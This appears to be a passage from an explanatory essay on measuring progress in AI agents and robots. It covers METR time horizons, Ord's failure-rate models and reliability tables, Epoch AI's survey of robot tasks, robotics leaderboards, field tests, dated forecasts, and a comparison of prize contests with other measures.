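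Success on real work has also risen quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. But this success rate is much lower than METR's figures suggest. An agent that succeeds 46 per cent of the time on tasks of around three hours has a 50 per cent time horizon of less than three hours, whereas an older model had reached 12 hours on METR's suite in February. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of task differ in many ways, but the time horizon is probably better as a record of growth than as a guide to what a model can do at work.

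METR has also proposed a measure that accounts for cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget up to which an AI agent gets more improvement for the money than a person. METR tested it on a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1 per cent gain in speed. It gave six models up to $10,000 each per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. Few contests record anything comparable, though METR tested only one project and calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

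### From half the time to 99 times in 100

Few employers would hand over work that a model gets wrong half the time, so the question is how much the horizon shrinks when the work has to be dependable. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. This is the formula used earlier for the desert races, with minutes in place of miles:

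P = 2^(−t/h)

Setting P to 0.99 gives t = h × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about h/69. A model with a 12-hour horizon would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. Across METR's full interval for Opus 4.6, that limit ranges from 4 to 57 minutes.

Ord had some good reasons to assume a constant failure rate. His curve has one adjustable number and fits METR's data about as well as METR's curve, which has two. The assumption also has a plausible mechanism, since a long task is a chain of steps and failing at any of them may spoil the whole task. And it explains why the horizons for 80 and 50 per cent success had been growing at almost the same rate, with doubling times of 213 and 212 days respectively.

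The evidence against it has since become stronger. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind after seeing a reanalysis of METR's data that let the failure rate vary. The new curve was

P = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

where λ sets the overall time scale and k shows how the failure rate changes. If k is 1, the rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, while people had about 0.37.

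OpenAI's figures for real work also show success falling more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. Under a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Success should therefore fall from 46 per cent at two to four hours to about 21 per cent at four to eight hours, but OpenAI found 35 per cent. In March it should have fallen from 23 to 5 per cent, but OpenAI found 13 per cent. The company estimated both the lengths and the success rates, and its staff may choose long tasks differently from short ones, so this is only supporting evidence.

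A falling failure rate implies a higher chance of success on tasks longer than the horizon but a lower chance on shorter ones, because more of the failures come early. The table applies both assumptions to a 12-hour horizon.

| Chance of success required | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
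| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | Less than 1 second |

The two assumptions can be checked against METR's published figures for 80 per cent success. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 per cent success and 25 minutes for 80 per cent. A constant failure rate predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes, and a falling rate predicts 21. For the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured horizon is 15 minutes, between the constant-rate prediction of 19 and the falling-rate prediction of 9. The comparison favours the falling rate for GPT-5, but it is not a clean test because METR reads both horizons off its own fitted curve.

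The figures at the bottom of the right-hand column are too uncertain to take literally. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. From that, the same formula implies that people are 99 per cent reliable only on tasks lasting a seventeenth of a second. The curves fit the middle of the data but are a poor guide to the ends. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the falling-rate curve but gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long, and he concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

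METR does not publish a figure for 99 per cent reliability. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model succeeds at least 99 times in 100, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row.

A model's success also depends more on the task than on chance, which matters more to someone deciding whether to use it. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If chance alone decided each run, it would succeed in all six attempts on at most 7 per cent of these tasks. Differences between tasks would also make the failure rate appear to fall, as Ord pointed out in 2025, in the same way that the weak vehicles in the desert dropped out early and left the strong ones running.

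Users can often find out by trial which tasks are in the third that GPT-5 does reliably. A horizon of ten minutes or 37 seconds greatly understates its ability on those tasks, while even the 50 per cent horizon overstates its ability on the third it always failed.

### Right once and right every time

A score from a single run can't show how dependable a model is. Suppose a model answers 97 of 100 easy questions correctly. If it always gets the same three wrong, a user can learn to avoid those and trust the rest. But if it has a 3 per cent chance of getting each question wrong every time it is asked, any answer may be wrong.

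Repeating the questions distinguishes the two cases. Over five runs, the first model would be right every time on 97 questions, but the second on only about 86, because 0.97⁵ is about 0.86. METR can tell them apart because it runs each model six times on every task.

Most contests hold too few runs for this, and some count only the best one, as the DARPA Robotics Challenge did.

### A survey of robot abilities

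None of these measures covers robots. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, looks for the best evidence from any kind of robot on each of 14 tasks. It considers reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and puts each task into one of five categories.

| Category | What it means | Tasks in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
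| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown some skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in lab | Robots show most of the skills, fairly reliably, in controlled conditions | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the job in a limited area | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
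| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially and pay their way | Picking varied items in a warehouse; manoeuvring underwater |

Robots do best at moving around. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass. Robots that handle objects work commercially where a company can arrange the surroundings to suit them. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in warehouses handle objects with over 99 per cent reliability.

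Transferring skills to new situations is the main bottleneck, and the survey's standard for it is stricter than a contest's. Holson's list of challenges required a robot to do a task once, while Rivière and Denain considered whether the ability would be useful elsewhere. Physical Intelligence's robot won a medal by unlocking a door with a key, but Rivière and Denain still put the insertion of small objects in their second-lowest category, because nobody had shown the robot opening a different lock. The robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock.

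Robots mostly achieve high reliability on narrow tasks. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, 99.4 per cent of them correctly. Physical Intelligence reports success rates of 95 per cent for T-shirts and shorts and 75 per cent for harder items such as jeans, but its robots can also fold unfamiliar clothes in a new home.

Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but Rivière and Denain do not think speed is the main obstacle. They argue that a robot can make up for it by working 20 hours a day. In a workplace, the longer hours only partly make up for the slower speed. A robot that takes three times as long does about 83 per cent as much in a day as a person on an eight-hour shift, and one that takes ten times as long does a quarter as much. The argument is stronger in a home, where the owner can go out while the robot folds the laundry.

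The survey's weakness is that its evidence comes largely from companies. Where no reliability figures exist, Rivière and Denain sometimes infer reliability from customers' continued use of the machine. The ratings also depend on how they worded each task. Cooking ranks low partly because they required a robot to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, a standard they admit is harder than the one for furniture. Other researchers could reasonably have placed several tasks a category higher or lower. And the ratings date quickly. Six months after the survey came out, robots did laundry in a real apartment at the Beijing games.

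### Leaderboards and field tests

A leaderboard replaces such judgements with repeated trials. On RoboArena, volunteers run two competing pieces of control software on a real robot arm, mostly picking things up and putting them down, and record which did better. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that the results feed an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players. In the standard version, software that leads by d points should win a share of comparisons equal to

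1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time. This suits robotics because every trial is expensive, and a tournament can rank many programs without testing every pair.

An Elo rating, like a football result, depends on the opponents and does not show how often the robot succeeds. But old software can keep competing against new software, as in the replayed RoboCup matches, which makes improvement visible. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* finds less improvement in robotics than among language models. An older program, π0.5, remains near the top of some leaderboards, and no program leads on all of them.

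RoboArena has had trouble with gaming. Some teams volunteered as evaluators but often did not complete all the comparisons assigned to them, and the site now marks programs that have had few trials. NVIDIA avoids this problem on its own leaderboard, RoboLab-120, by having its staff run every test in simulation. The newest NVIDIA model ranks first there. It may deserve to, but the result is open to doubt because nobody outside the company runs the tests.

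Ranking entries in real homes is even harder. An earlier household-robot contest at Meta drew about 60 entries in simulation, and its organisers briefly tried three of them in a real apartment.

Field tests do not rank robots. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, followed three robots from 2023 to 2025 as they cleaned a park, cleaned a pedestrian underpass and helped visitors in a library. A panel of specialists assessed task performance, interaction with people, safety and economic viability, first in controlled conditions and later among the public. Memmesheimer has won RoboCup@Home five times and Behnke is a co-author, so the team is not hostile to contests, but it concludes that they fall short of real conditions because a fair comparison needs a structured task that organisers can repeat.

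Safety tests are an example of what a contest can miss. Industrial standards use objects such as a dark cylinder the size of a leg to test whether a robot detects people. These standards are written for healthy adults who have learned about the risks at work, but a robot in a park will encounter children who have not.

Memmesheimer and colleagues could make few numerical comparisons among the three robots, because picking up litter and answering questions in a library have little in common. The people deploying each robot also proposed the measures used to judge it, although the panel then revised them. Field tests are therefore a poor measure of how fast robotics is advancing, although they work well for checking whether a particular robot is ready for a particular place.

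### Forecasts with dates

A forecast with a date attached measures progress against what people expected. It can cover any subject, including ones with no benchmark, but its errors may reflect the forecaster's judgment more than the state of the technology.

The 2022 Metaculus essay *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* compared forecasts on that prediction site with events in nine fields. It found two clear surprises, programming and the video game StarCraft, both because progress came early. Shortly before an AI beat a professional StarCraft player, forecasters thought such a win was 18 months away. Image generation was "kinda" a surprise. Protein folding, poker and a test of language understanding were not, and three fields, including physical tasks for robots, were still open.

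Two surprises in six settled fields are weak evidence of acceleration. If each forecast had an 80 per cent chance of being right, two or more would be wrong about a third of the time. Nobody defined "surprise" in advance, according to the essay. In one of the open fields, the game Montezuma's Revenge, the expected date had passed without success.

Forecasts are more informative when they concern a continuous measure, because readers can see how large the error was. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought very fast progress was possible, perhaps reaching a time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 that month. Greenblatt put the doubling time in 2025 at about 135 days, down from about 210 historically. At the 2025 rate, models would reach 8 hours about eight months later than in his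 fast scenario.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, predicted faster early progress than occurred. Commenters on tdo's post pointed out that the scenario's steepest curve put the 80 per cent horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes in August. The scenario also predicted that models would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, by the end of August. Scores had risen from about 64 to 75 per cent by then, roughly half the predicted gain.

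Holson made the opposite mistake. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" robots' abilities. Honest forecasting should produce errors in both directions, so a list of only one kind of surprise, like the examples in *The Second Machine Age*, is weak evidence about the overall pace of progress.

### Where a contest is the better test

The table compares prize contests with other measures of progress. These include deployment records, such as crash and ride figures for driverless taxis, which are the best evidence of reliability but exist only once a technology is in use.

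| Measure | Who chooses the tasks | Can someone rerun it? | Breadth | Reliability | Cost | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize contest | Organisers, sometimes with entrants' advice | Rarely under the same conditions | One kind of task or a few | Little, since one good run often wins | Seldom recorded in full | Not measured |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Designers of many benchmarks | Mostly, while the models are available | Wide, but no robots | Little | Not measured | Not measured |
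| METR's time horizon | METR | Yes, by METR; some tasks are private | Mainly software work | Fair at 50% and 80%, unknown at 99% | Only in the expenditure horizon | Not measured |
| Epoch AI's robot survey | Two researchers | No, but others can update it | 14 varied tasks | As far as companies disclose it | Some prices | Yes, in its categories |
| Robot leaderboards | Hosts and volunteers | Yes | Mostly moving objects | Relative results over many trials | Not measured | Not measured |
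| Field tests | Deployers and a panel | Partly | One job per robot | Some, over repeated visits | Yes | Trial use |
| Deployment records | Customers | No | One service | The best evidence | Partly, through prices | Yes |
| Dated forecasts | Whoever writes the question | No | Any subject | Only if the question asks | Only if the question asks | Only if the question asks |

Contests show better than other measures whether a whole system works outside its makers' laboratory on a set day. Benchmarks and time horizons test software, and testers can restart a run if their equipment fails, as METR's often do. On a contest day, the sensors, batteries, radio links, software and operators all have to work together, and many of the failures described in earlier sections came from the connections between them. A benchmark of any single component would have missed three of these failures. A television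 screen near the start seems to have jammed Boss's GPS, a slightly longer drill bit caused problems for KAIST's robot, and two of the leading systems in the AI Cyber Challenge stopped running.

Contests also make failures public. All 23 vehicles in the 2005 desert race started in public on the same morning, so it is known that 18 did not finish. Rivière and Denain had no count of failures for most of their household tasks, since a company that films 20 attempts can publish only the best one.

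A contest can also get people to attempt something nobody has tried. The robot survey rates connecting the cables inside a PC as far from practical use, partly because no robot had attempted the full job. Holson's tasks were in much the same position until he offered medals, and it then turned out that an existing model could do most of them. Cabling a PC might be just as easy or much harder. A survey can't settle that without an attempt to rate, and a forecaster can only guess, but organizers could find out by holding a contest with a few PCs to cable.
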